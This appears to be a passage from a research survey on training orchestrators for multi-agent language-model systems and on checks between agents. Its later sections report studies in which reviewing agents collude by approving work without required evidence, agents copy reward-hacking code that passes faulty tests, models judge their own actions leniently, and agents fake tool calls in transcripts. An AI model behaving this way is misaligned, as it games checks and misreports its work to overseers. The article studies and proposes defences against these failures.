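| Individual | A sub-agent's own part is correct | Doing easy parts well while the whole job fails |
| Role | The reply meets a rubric for reply writers | Satisfying a rubric that doesn't suit the role |
| Process | A judge finds each step sound | Adding needless steps that score well |
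| Tool use | A tool call succeeds | Making needless calls |
| Debate or verifier | A judge approves a message | Writing longer messages, or sharing the judge's errors |
| Orchestration | The work is split up and finishes quickly | Starting sub-agents that do nothing useful |
| Combination | A weighted sum of the others | Pursuing whichever term is easiest to raise |

More frequent rewards give the policy more guidance, but each added reward is another one it can exploit. Most of the larger systems combine several rewards, and developers set the weights by hand in every combination Zhang reviewed. Of the 84 works in Zhang's collection, only eight attach a reward or other training signal to the orchestrator's decisions, compared with 23 that attach one to individual agents.

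### Training only the orchestrator

*Kimi K2.5* (Moonshot's Kimi Team, 2026) avoids part of the credit assignment problem by freezing the sub-agents, which are copies of earlier versions of the model. Training treats their output as outside information, like a search result, so it doesn't reward an idle sub-agent when the team succeeds or penalize a competent one when the team fails. The orchestrator still loses reward when a sub-agent makes a mistake, so it learns to delegate in ways that suit those particular sub-agents. To save computation, training starts with small sub-agents and switches to larger ones later.

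The orchestrator's reward has three terms:

r = r_perf + λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish

The main term, r_perf, scores the final result. If it were the only term, the orchestrator could learn to do everything itself, which the Kimi Team calls "serial collapse". An orchestrator that delegates badly at first may get better results alone, and so get no practice at delegating.

To prevent this, r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for starting sub-agents. Zhang describes it as a reward for real speedup, but the Kimi Team calls it an "instantiation reward". An instantiation reward is easier to exploit than a reward for speedup, because the orchestrator can raise it by starting many sub-agents without dividing the task usefully.

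The third term, r_finish, counters that by rewarding the share of sub-agents that complete their assignments. An orchestrator could presumably still earn this reward by handing out trivial assignments. The Kimi Team therefore reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that by the end the reward depends only on the final result.

The way training calculates advantages determines how quickly the extra terms lose influence. Suppose all eight attempts at a task fail, but in four of them the orchestrator delegates and every sub-agent finishes. If both weights are 0.1 and both terms equal 1, those four attempts get a reward of 0.2 and the other four get 0. Kimi K2.5's training subtracts the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so the advantages are +0.1 and −0.1. Once the weights have fallen to 0.001, the advantages are +0.001 and −0.001. Standard GRPO, which does divide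 by it, would give +1 and −1 in both cases, so in groups like this the extra terms would affect training just as strongly until the weights reached exactly zero.

The training tasks also encourage the orchestrator to delegate, though they don't instruct it to. Often, they involve searching so many independent sources that a single agent would struggle to finish within its step limit.

Extra reward terms aren't always necessary. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter orchestrator trained only on the end result. It outperformed every individual model it directed, on benchmarks that included programming problems and graduate-level science questions.

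### Counting critical steps

A team working in parallel can take more steps than a single agent and still finish sooner. To reflect this, the Kimi Team limits an attempt's critical steps instead of its total steps:

Critical steps = Σ_t (S_main,t + max_i S_sub,i,t)

For each stage *t*, the formula adds the orchestrator's own steps to the steps of the slowest sub-agent working in that stage.

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three sub-agents and another to combine their results. The sub-agents take 5, 9 and 4 steps. Only the longest sub-agent run counts toward the critical steps, so the first stage has 1 + 9 = 10 and the last has 1, which gives 11. The total number of steps is 2 + 5 + 9 + 4 = 20.

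If the orchestrator splits the nine-step job into jobs of five and four steps, the critical steps fall to 7 while the total stays at 20. The measure therefore favours an even division of work, but it doesn't discourage waste. Without the split, adding a fourth sub-agent that spends nine steps on a useless search raises the total to 29 but leaves the critical steps at 11.

Critical steps produce one number for the whole attempt, so they don't show which agent caused the delay. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (Shi, Zheng and Lou, 2026) describes LAMaS, a system that adjusts the time penalty for each agent. LAMaS finds the longest chain of work that passes through an agent and divides its duration by that of the longest chain overall. The choice of that agent receives this fraction of the time penalty. If every step in the example takes one second, the fraction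 is 11/11 for the nine-step agent, 7/11 for the five-step agent and 6/11 for the four-step agent, so training discourages the choice of the nine-step agent most.

### What Kimi K2.5 gained

The Kimi Team compared the trained orchestrator and its sub-agents with Kimi K2.5 working alone:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (hard web research) | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
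| Moonshot's own test of large parallel jobs | 41.6% | 58.3% |

The team's gain on BrowseComp shrinks to 3.5 points when the single agent can discard its history each time its context fills up, which raises the single agent's score to 74.9%. Much of the team's advantage there may come from giving each sub-agent a fresh context. Moonshot designed its own test to reward dividing up the work, so a large gain on that test is unsurprising.

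On WideSearch, the team reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as the single agent, and the speedup was largest at the highest score. These figures measure elapsed time, not the extra computation from running many sub-agents at once. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator could take up to 15 steps and each sub-agent up to 100.

Comparing a team with a single agent also doesn't show how much the orchestrator's training contributed. Measuring that would require running the same team with an untrained orchestrator. The Kimi Team reports that accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together during training, but either could have caused the other. Zhang points out that Moonshot has not published the schedule for reducing the weights, or enough detail about the data and each component's effect for others to reproduce the method.

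### Charging for each call

In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) train an orchestrator to avoid wasted work. The orchestrator is an 8-billion-parameter model that can call search tools, a code interpreter and other language models, including some much larger than itself. They train it with GRPO, rewarding correct outcomes, low cost and short delays, and following the user's preferences about which tools to use.

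Each training task comes with a set of weights, p_k, that represent what the user cares about. The training program rescales each measurement, m_k, to lie between 0 and 1 within the group of attempts, and calculates:

R = Σ p_k m_k if the attempt solves the task, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a user gives correctness a weight of 1 and low cost a weight of 0.5:

| Attempt | Cost | Correct? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
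| Cheap success | 10 cents | Yes | 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4 |
| Expensive success | 30 cents | Yes | 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.0 |
| Very cheap failure | 5 cents | No | 0 |

A failed attempt gets no reward, however few resources it used, whereas early in Kimi K2.5's training a failed attempt could get some reward for delegating. The useless search of the help pages would now lower the reward for a successful refund, so training would discourage it. But all the decisions in one attempt still share a single reward, so if a good plan includes one wasted call, training penalizes the plan along with the call.

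The reward also depends on the quality of the checks. For tasks with a simulated database, a program checks the final records and the agent's messages, much as τ-bench does. For other questions, GPT-5 compares the answer with a reference.

Su and colleagues tested the orchestrator on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions from many fields, on FRAMES, which tests factual reasoning, and on τ²-bench. The costs and times are averages over HLE and FRAMES:

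| System | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-bench | Cost | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B directing other models, untrained | 30.6% | 68.9% | 72.3% | 27.6 cents | 18.3 |
| The same model after training | 37.1% | 76.3% | 80.2% | 9.2 cents | 8.2 |
| GPT-5 directing other models | 21.2% | 57.5% | 62.3% | 17.8 cents | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 with basic tools only | 35.1% | 74.0% | 77.7% | 30.2 cents | 19.8 |

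The top two rows use the same model and tools, so the differences between them come from training. Training raised every score by at least 6.5 points and cut the cost by two thirds. The untrained Qwen model relied heavily on GPT-5, while GPT-5 mostly delegated to its smaller version, GPT-5 mini. The trained model spread its calls more evenly.

The lead over GPT-5 is less certain, because OpenAI reported 84.2% for GPT-5 on τ²-bench and Su and colleagues could reproduce only 77.7%. The developers say on NVIDIA's *ToolOrchestra* project site that they have not tried an orchestrator larger than 8 billion parameters, so the gains may not carry over to larger ones.

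Training on randomly varied sets of tools and prices seems to have kept the orchestrator from depending on particular models. With models it had not seen in training, it still scored higher and cost less than the six untrained orchestrators. Its τ²-bench score fell to 48.8%, though, so good delegation could not make up for the change of models.

### Comparing decisions from the same starting point

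Two attempts at a refund may differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell from their rewards how much any one decision mattered. *E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by returning to a point partway through an attempt and trying something else from there.

Their orchestrator, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, works towards one intermediate goal, or milestone, at a time. For each milestone, it writes a plan that lists the sub-tasks and their dependencies and assigns each sub-task to a sub-agent. Independent sub-tasks run in parallel, and the results inform the next milestone. As with Kimi K2.5, the sub-agents stay frozen.

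Training begins with several complete attempts at a task. The program then picks decisions at random, keeps everything that happened before each one, and has the orchestrator decide again and continue to the end of the task. The orchestrator can replace both a milestone and its plan, or only the plan. After several rounds, the attempts form trees that branch at these decisions. In the shop, two branches might share the same order lookup, after which one plan is to ask Mei Davis to confirm and the other is to issue the return immediately. If the branches with the confirmation step succeed more often, the shared lookup can't explain the difference.

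Each decision gets three rewards. The performance reward depends on how many of the attempts that followed the decision succeeded. Liu and colleagues calculate the probability that the decision's true success rate is higher than that of an imaginary decision that failed every time in the same number of attempts. If *k* of *n* attempts succeeded, and B is the beta function, this is:

R_perf = 1 − B(k + 1, 2n − k + 2) / B(k + 1, n − k + 1)

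| Successes after the decision | Performance reward |
|---|---|
| None, out of any number | 0.50 |
| 1 of 1 | 0.83 |
| 1 of 2 | 0.80 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.92 |
| 4 of 4 | 0.996 |

The reward is higher for four successes in four attempts than for one in one, which makes sense because a single success may be luck. But it is also higher for two successes in four than for one in one. The reward measures how strong the evidence is that a decision can succeed at all, so it can favour a mediocre decision that has more branches below it.

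The cost reward is positive if a decision's later costs were lower than the average for the alternatives tried from the same point. Unlike ToolOrchestra's reward, it also credits decisions that led to cheap failures. The completeness reward is 1 if the milestone or plan has the required format and runs, and 0 otherwise.

Liu and colleagues normalize each reward separately to get its own advantage, then combine the advantages. Performance rewards all lie between 0.5 and 1, so their standard deviation can't exceed 0.25, while cost rewards usually have a standard deviation of about 1. If the two were added with equal weights, cost would influence training at least four times as much as performance. Normalizing them separately gives them the same spread, so the developer can choose how much each should count.

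Across seven benchmarks and two sets of sub-agents, the trained orchestrator beat the strongest competitor by 0.7 to 3.8 points and achieved 1.16 to 1.59 times as much per cost-weighted token. On GAIA, a test of general research tasks, it scored 20.5% with Qwen2.5-7B sub-agents and 45.7% with GPT-5 mini. It had trained only with the Qwen sub-agents, so what it learned carried over to stronger ones.

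Removing one component at a time gives a clearer picture of what helped. Each cell shows the average score and the thousands of sub-agent tokens per task, weighted by cost:

| Version | Mathematics | Simulated home and shop | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 52.3% / 6.2 | 66.5% / 3.3 | 14.2% / 10.4 |
| Independent attempts instead of trees | 48.8% / 7.8 | 62.3% / 4.4 | 10.0% / 11.8 |
| Plain success rate as the performance reward | 50.1% / 6.5 | 63.2% / 3.3 | 12.5% / 10.9 |
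| No cost reward | 50.6% / 11.3 | 65.1% / 5.7 | 13.5% / 12.9 |
| Rewards added before normalizing | 50.5% / 7.2 | 64.5% / 3.5 | 12.9% / 10.9 |

Replacing the trees lowered scores the most, which supports the idea that orchestrators learn more from matched comparisons. The performance reward also worked better than a plain success rate. Dropping the cost reward lowered scores only slightly but raised token use by between 24% and 82%.

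The orchestrator also learned to choose sub-agents according to the task. During training, the share of calls that went to the cheaper of two sub-agents rose from 59% to 75% on mathematics problems and fell from 55% to 32% on household tasks. An orchestrator that only minimized cost would have used the cheaper sub-agent more often on both.

### Scoring a plan without running it

Building these trees takes a lot of computation because every new branch means running the sub-agents again. *Reward Modeling for Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Tsang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces OrchRM, a method that trains a reward model to score the orchestrator's decisions directly. OrchRM uses the intermediate results of earlier runs to form pairs of better and worse orchestrations, without human labels. Once trained on these pairs, the reward model can score a new orchestration before any sub-agent starts.

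It learns with the Bradley–Terry formula, the same one that Kwok and colleagues use to turn scores into wins. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it as:

P(y₁ is better than y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r(y) is the reward model's score for orchestration y. If one orchestration scores 2.0 and another 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the formula gives the first an 82% chance of being better. Training adjusts the scores to raise the probability that the formula assigns to the known winner of each pair.

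Adding 10 to both scores would leave the probability at 82%. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) points out that this kind of training determines only the differences between scores. These differences are enough for GRPO and for picking the best of several plans, but not for deciding whether the best plan is good enough to run.

Tsang and colleagues report that OrchRM cut the tokens needed for training by up to a factor of ten, and that using it to choose among orchestrations raised accuracy by up to 8%. The gains appeared in mathematics, web-based questions and questions that combine several facts. However, a reward model that scores plans without execution results can't penalize a plan that looks sensible but fails in practice. Lin and colleagues' trained judge had the same weakness when it was given only plans. A policy could also learn to exploit the reward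 model, so its scores need to be checked regularly against real runs.

### Learning when to stop

In the systems that Zhang reviewed up to May 2026, the orchestrator stops when it reaches a step limit or receives an outside signal that the task is done. Some newer systems train the decision to stop, usually together with other decisions.

*Uno-Orchestra* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains a 7-billion-parameter orchestrator that has at most eight turns and chooses at each one whether to delegate more work or end the task with a final answer. A correct answer earns a reward between 0.9 and 1.0, depending on the cost of the run, and a wrong one earns at most 0.1. Stopping early with a correct answer therefore earns slightly more than continuing, while stopping early with a wrong one loses almost the whole reward. The system averaged 77.0% across 13 benchmarks, about 16% above the strongest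 competing workflow system, but this result reflects how well it divides tasks and chooses models as well as when it stops.

Cui and colleagues' way of assigning credit may do a poor job of teaching the orchestrator when to stop and answer. They calculate a separate advantage for each turn by comparing it with the same turn in other attempts, but only where the orchestrator took the same type of action. If final answers and delegations count as different types, training never compares them directly. Suppose the orchestrator answers immediately in four attempts and fails, and delegates in four others and succeeds. Each attempt is then compared only with others that had the same action and result, so training on this group does little to teach the orchestrator to delegate.

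MAS-Loop rewards its Refiner more directly for a related decision, whether to accept a team's design, but the Refiner makes that decision only once, after a complete run.

Shi and colleagues train a small controller for LAMaS that decides after each agent finishes whether to continue. They can use ordinary regression instead of reinforcement learning because a complete run contains every shorter run. The complete run therefore shows what would have happened if the team had stopped earlier, but not what would have happened if the orchestrator had started another sub-agent.

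The controller learns to predict:

Δ_k = R_k − R_N

R_k is the reward for stopping after *k* agents have finished, and R_N is the reward for letting all N finish. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and each second subtracts 0.01 from the reward. If the team has the right answer after 20 seconds and would still have it after 50, Δ is 0.80 − 0.50 = +0.30, and stopping is better. If the answer at 20 seconds is wrong and the final one is right, Δ is −0.20 − 0.50 = −0.70, and the team should continue.

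On school mathematics problems, LAMaS answered 93.7% correctly in an average of 11.7 seconds. MaAS, an earlier trained system of the same kind, answered 93.4% correctly in 48.1 seconds. LAMaS is faster partly because it chooses faster teams and partly because its controller can stop a team early. The controller bases its prediction on the question, the share of agents that have finished and the share whose answers agree. It may therefore stop a team early when the agents agree on a wrong answer.

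## When agents that check one another stop checking

Agents can also agree because they have stopped checking. Suppose two of the shop's agents handle refunds and review each other's work. A rule requires each to read the complete log of the other's tool calls before approving a refund. Neither agent is trying to deceive the other, and nobody tells them to relax the rule. In experiments from late 2026, most pairs in a similar position stopped following the rule within a few rounds.

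### Why skipping the check pays

*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which two agents work side by side for ten episodes. In each episode, each agent completes its own task, such as looking for a bug in some code. The agents then exchange messages and accept or reject each other's work. An agent may accept only if it has received the other's complete log. But the logs run to thousands of characters, and an agent can send only about 1,000 per episode. The complete log therefore never arrives, so an agent that follows the rule must always reject.

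After each episode, the game awards ten points for every verdict that matches whether the work was actually correct. The instructions ask the agents to maximize their points while following the rule, but the points themselves don't depend on the rule. If the other agent is right 90% of the time, the two habits compare like this:

| Reviewer's habit | Verdicts that match the facts | Average points per verdict |
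|---|---|---|
| Always accepts, without evidence | 90% | 9 |
| Always rejects, as the rule requires | 10% | 1 |

So an agent that follows the rule learns from accurate feedback that it is usually wrong. The pressure to stop checking grows as the agents get better at their tasks.

A penalty for accepting bad work can offset this, but the right size depends on how often the other agent is right. Suppose an agent gains 1 point for a correct verdict and loses 1 for rejecting good work. If the other agent is right 90% of the time, always rejecting scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average. The penalty for accepting bad work must be 17 points for always accepting to score equally low, since 0.9 − 0.1 × 17 = −0.8. If the other agent is right 99% of the time, the penalty must be 197 points.

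The agents also write a private note after each episode and keep it in memory, and they usually relax the rule in these notes before they break it. By the fourth episode, one agent had written, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and it then accepted. Luo and colleagues call an episode collusive if both agents accept without the log, whether or not they planned it.

The game comes from *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026), by Shi, Zhang and Yang, who tested it on ten models. Collusion appeared in 93.6% of their runs, and limiting how much of the history agents could see reduced it. On the ten task sequences that Luo and colleagues later used for testing, the share of collusive episodes ranged from 14% for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks, 91.5%, and colluded in 82% of episodes. Gemma solved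 86%, so it colluded far less often than Opus despite having nearly the same incentive.

### Rewarding the evidence behind a verdict

Luo and colleagues leave the game as it is, including the misleading points, and train the model with a different reward:

| Did the complete log arrive? | Verdict | Training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Correct | +1 |
| Yes | Wrong | −1 |
| No | Reject | 0 |
| No | Accept | −1 |

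An agent that hasn't received the log earns more reward by rejecting than by accepting, however often the other agent is right. A correct verdict made with the log earns more than a rejection made without evidence, so rejecting everything isn't the best policy when the log can be sent. A program, not a judge model, checks whether the log arrived by searching the messages for its text.

The training method is a version of GRPO that compares each verdict with those the same agent gave in the same episode of other attempts, so a correct rejection earns credit even if the agents collude later in the game. Each private note gets the reward of the verdict that follows it, and each message gets the average reward of the two agents' verdicts. The agents get a separate reward for their own tasks, +1 for a correct result and −1 for a wrong one. This task reward matters because the same model does the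 work and the reviewing. After four rounds of training without the task reward, the model solved 80.8% of its tasks and colluded in 25.0% of episodes, compared with 86.7% and 8.3% with it.

The full training used Qwen3.6-27B and only 192 games of six episodes each. In some of these games the agents could send the log. On ten new task sequences of ten episodes each, where the log could not be sent, the results were:

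| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which both agents accept without the log | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Verdicts that accept without the log | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Verdicts that accept incorrect work | 10.5% | 0.5% |
| Tasks solved | 87.0% | 87.0% |

Including games in which the log could be sent, task success fell from 87.0% to 86.5%. The uncertainty range for this change runs from a loss of 5.2 points to a gain of 4.0, so the test can't rule out a modest drop.

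Training made the agents less likely to relax the rule when the game scored a rejection as wrong. The untrained model wrote a note relaxing it 78% of the time, compared with 32% for the trained model. After such a note, the untrained model accepted without the log in the next episode 72% of the time, compared with 9% for the trained model.

When the log could be sent, the trained agents accepted 92.3% of the work whose log had arrived, about the same share as before. However, in 33.0% of their verdicts, down from 47.5%, they still accepted work that the program counted as lacking a complete log. In over a third of these cases, the whole log had arrived, but in a slightly different format.

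Luo and colleagues tested one model in one game. The trained model still followed the rule when they reworded it or changed the message limit, but they did not try a different rule. The method needs a rule whose evidence a program can confirm, so the rule could be "accept only after the tests pass" but not "accept only if the explanation is convincing".

When the log can't be sent, the trained agents' obedience leads them to reject nearly everything, although 87% of the work is correct. Training stops them from approving work without evidence, but the team still can't get good work approved until someone gives it a way to share that evidence.

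### Breaking up collusion after it has formed

A developer who discovers such a pair could stop the reward, punish the agents, replace one of them or erase their memories. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tried all of these in a shorter version of the game. For each of three models, Cahyono saved the histories of 15 pairs once they had colluded twice, then resumed each history with one change. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted without the log:

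| Change | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and the reward continues | 78% | 100% | 97% |
| The reward stops and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Ten-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent's memory erased, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both memories erased, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| Both memories erased, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

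Pairs of agents that had never received the reward never colluded, so the reward starts the collusion. Memory then sustains it after the reward stops. Erasing both agents' memories ended collusion completely only when the reward also stopped, because otherwise the agents could learn to collude again.

Erasing one agent's memory amounts to replacing that agent with a newcomer. When the reward had stopped, the newcomer never accepted without the log, but its partner still did so in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. When the reward continued, collusion usually returned, even if the newcomer came from a different model. In runs with such a newcomer, collusion formed again within five episodes in 69 of 90 cases.

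Partial erasure did not reliably stop collusion either. Cahyono removed either the pair's messages, their private notes or the reasons they had given for their verdicts, and collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and removed part. These rates may overstate how persistent collusion is, because the experiment used only pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes.

Letting the agents send complete logs worked best. Agents that had been colluding began to read the logs immediately and accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of work in which Cahyono had planted faults.

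### How one accepted cheat spreads

An agent can also learn to break a rule from what its teammates got away with. For example, a sub-agent that finds a refund approved without customer confirmation might treat it as a precedent. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing each experiment's design and main analysis in advance.

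Every agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass a test, and asked the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task as specified. An agent cheated if it wrote code just to pass the faulty test. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone.

In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code. A program labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record held only honest work. These records came from live teams, so some of the gap may come from problems on which several agents would have cheated regardless of the record. When Vaid controlled the number of accepted cheats in the record, adding one raised the cheating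 rate from 44% to 96%.

The starting rate of 44% is probably high because one sentence told agents that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Single agents that read this sentence and saw no one else's work cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Team agents that had an empty record and did not read the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

Other experiments changed only the cheat's label. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid also tried an AI reviewer, which approved only one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. That is nearly five times the rate for agents working alone, though the set-ups differed.

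Rejection may do so little to stop copying because the rejected code still shows agents how to pass the faulty test. Acceptance also signals that cheating is allowed. The experiments support both explanations, since agents copied more when the code was labeled "accepted", but most still copied without that label.

Warnings worked better when they came early. After an honest agent sent a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule, the cheating rate was 20% if the cheat had no label and 82% if it was already labelled as accepted in the record. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater and no labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem in the same networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

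The behavior also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may not hold in other settings. All the tasks were programming problems with a test that honest code could not pass. In most experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat.

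### Separating the checker from the worker

These results are a reason to keep a checker from seeing the worker's conversation and history, and experiments on single reviews support this. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate actions such as code changes, either in a new conversation or later in the conversation where the action appeared as the model's own. The models often judged the same action more leniently in the original conversation. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the files. Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference by itself, so removing the author's name would not fix the problem. The bias was strongest for actions the model had just produced, so testing a self-checking agent on other models' work can make it look more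 reliable than it is.

The strongest practical evidence comes from Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, who compared 17 ways of adding checks to seven coding models. In four of them, a separate critic started in a fresh context, ran its own tests and returned its findings to the worker, but could not change the work. Asking the worker to recheck its own work at the end was less effective for its cost:

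| Check | Gain on Terminal-Bench | Gain on SWE-bench Verified | Cost compared with no added check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker told its work is rejected and must continue | 2.1 to 6.0 points | 4.1 to 6.2 points | 1.48 to 1.76 times |
| Separate critic | 5.9 to 9.5 points | 3.9 to 6.6 points | 1.00 to 1.25 times |

The critic differed from the worker in its context, its model and the tests it ran, so the comparison can't show which of these helped. Letting the critic read the worker's full trajectory as well as its changes gave no consistent advantage.

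In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tried to separate some of these factors using 150 errors planted in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts. The same model had an F1 score of 28.6% when it reviewed the work in a fresh session and 27.1% when it reviewed it in the original session, a difference that could be chance. In the earlier *Cross-Context Review* (2026), however, Song found that a second review works better in a new session than in the same one.

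One review by the original model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. But the mixed pair was not clearly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. A cheaper model from another developer scored no higher than the original model.

Separate memories have been tested less. After agents had seen an accepted cheat, Vaid gave them a new problem with an empty record. Of those that continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% for agents that had not seen an accepted cheat. The new context removed most of the effect, but in Cahyono's game fresh agents learned to collude again while the reward continued.

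### Evidence the team can't alter

A separate checker still needs something reliable to check against. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that separate verifiers blocked most cheating code, though they also rejected some genuine solutions. Most of the verifiers accepted more cheating code when they could see that it had passed the official tests. Cheating code could pass those tests too, so the results misled the verifiers.

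Grounding the checker in sound evidence also matters when its verdicts become rewards. Zhang warns that if a judge and a policy come from the same model family, they can drift together until the judge's score means little. Most remedies in the survey only detect this drift, but one trains the judge against Lean's proof checker, which doesn't depend on another model's opinion.

Vaid proposes labelling work as accepted only after it passes tests the agents can't see, and removing rejected cheats from the shared record, but the experiments tested neither. Luo and colleagues suggest signed tool outputs, or logs that agents can add to but not edit, because a reviewer has no original to compare with the log it receives. OpenAI's agents did fake tool calls in their own transcripts during the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. No one has yet combined the training with logs that agents can't edit.

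In the shop, the reviewer could read the payment record directly from the database instead of asking the agent that issued the refund. The critics that Zhang and colleagues tested had similar access to the finished work, but each one started fresh. The agents in the game learned to stop checking as feedback accumulated over many episodes with the same partner. None of these studies tested a critic with direct access to the work under those conditions.
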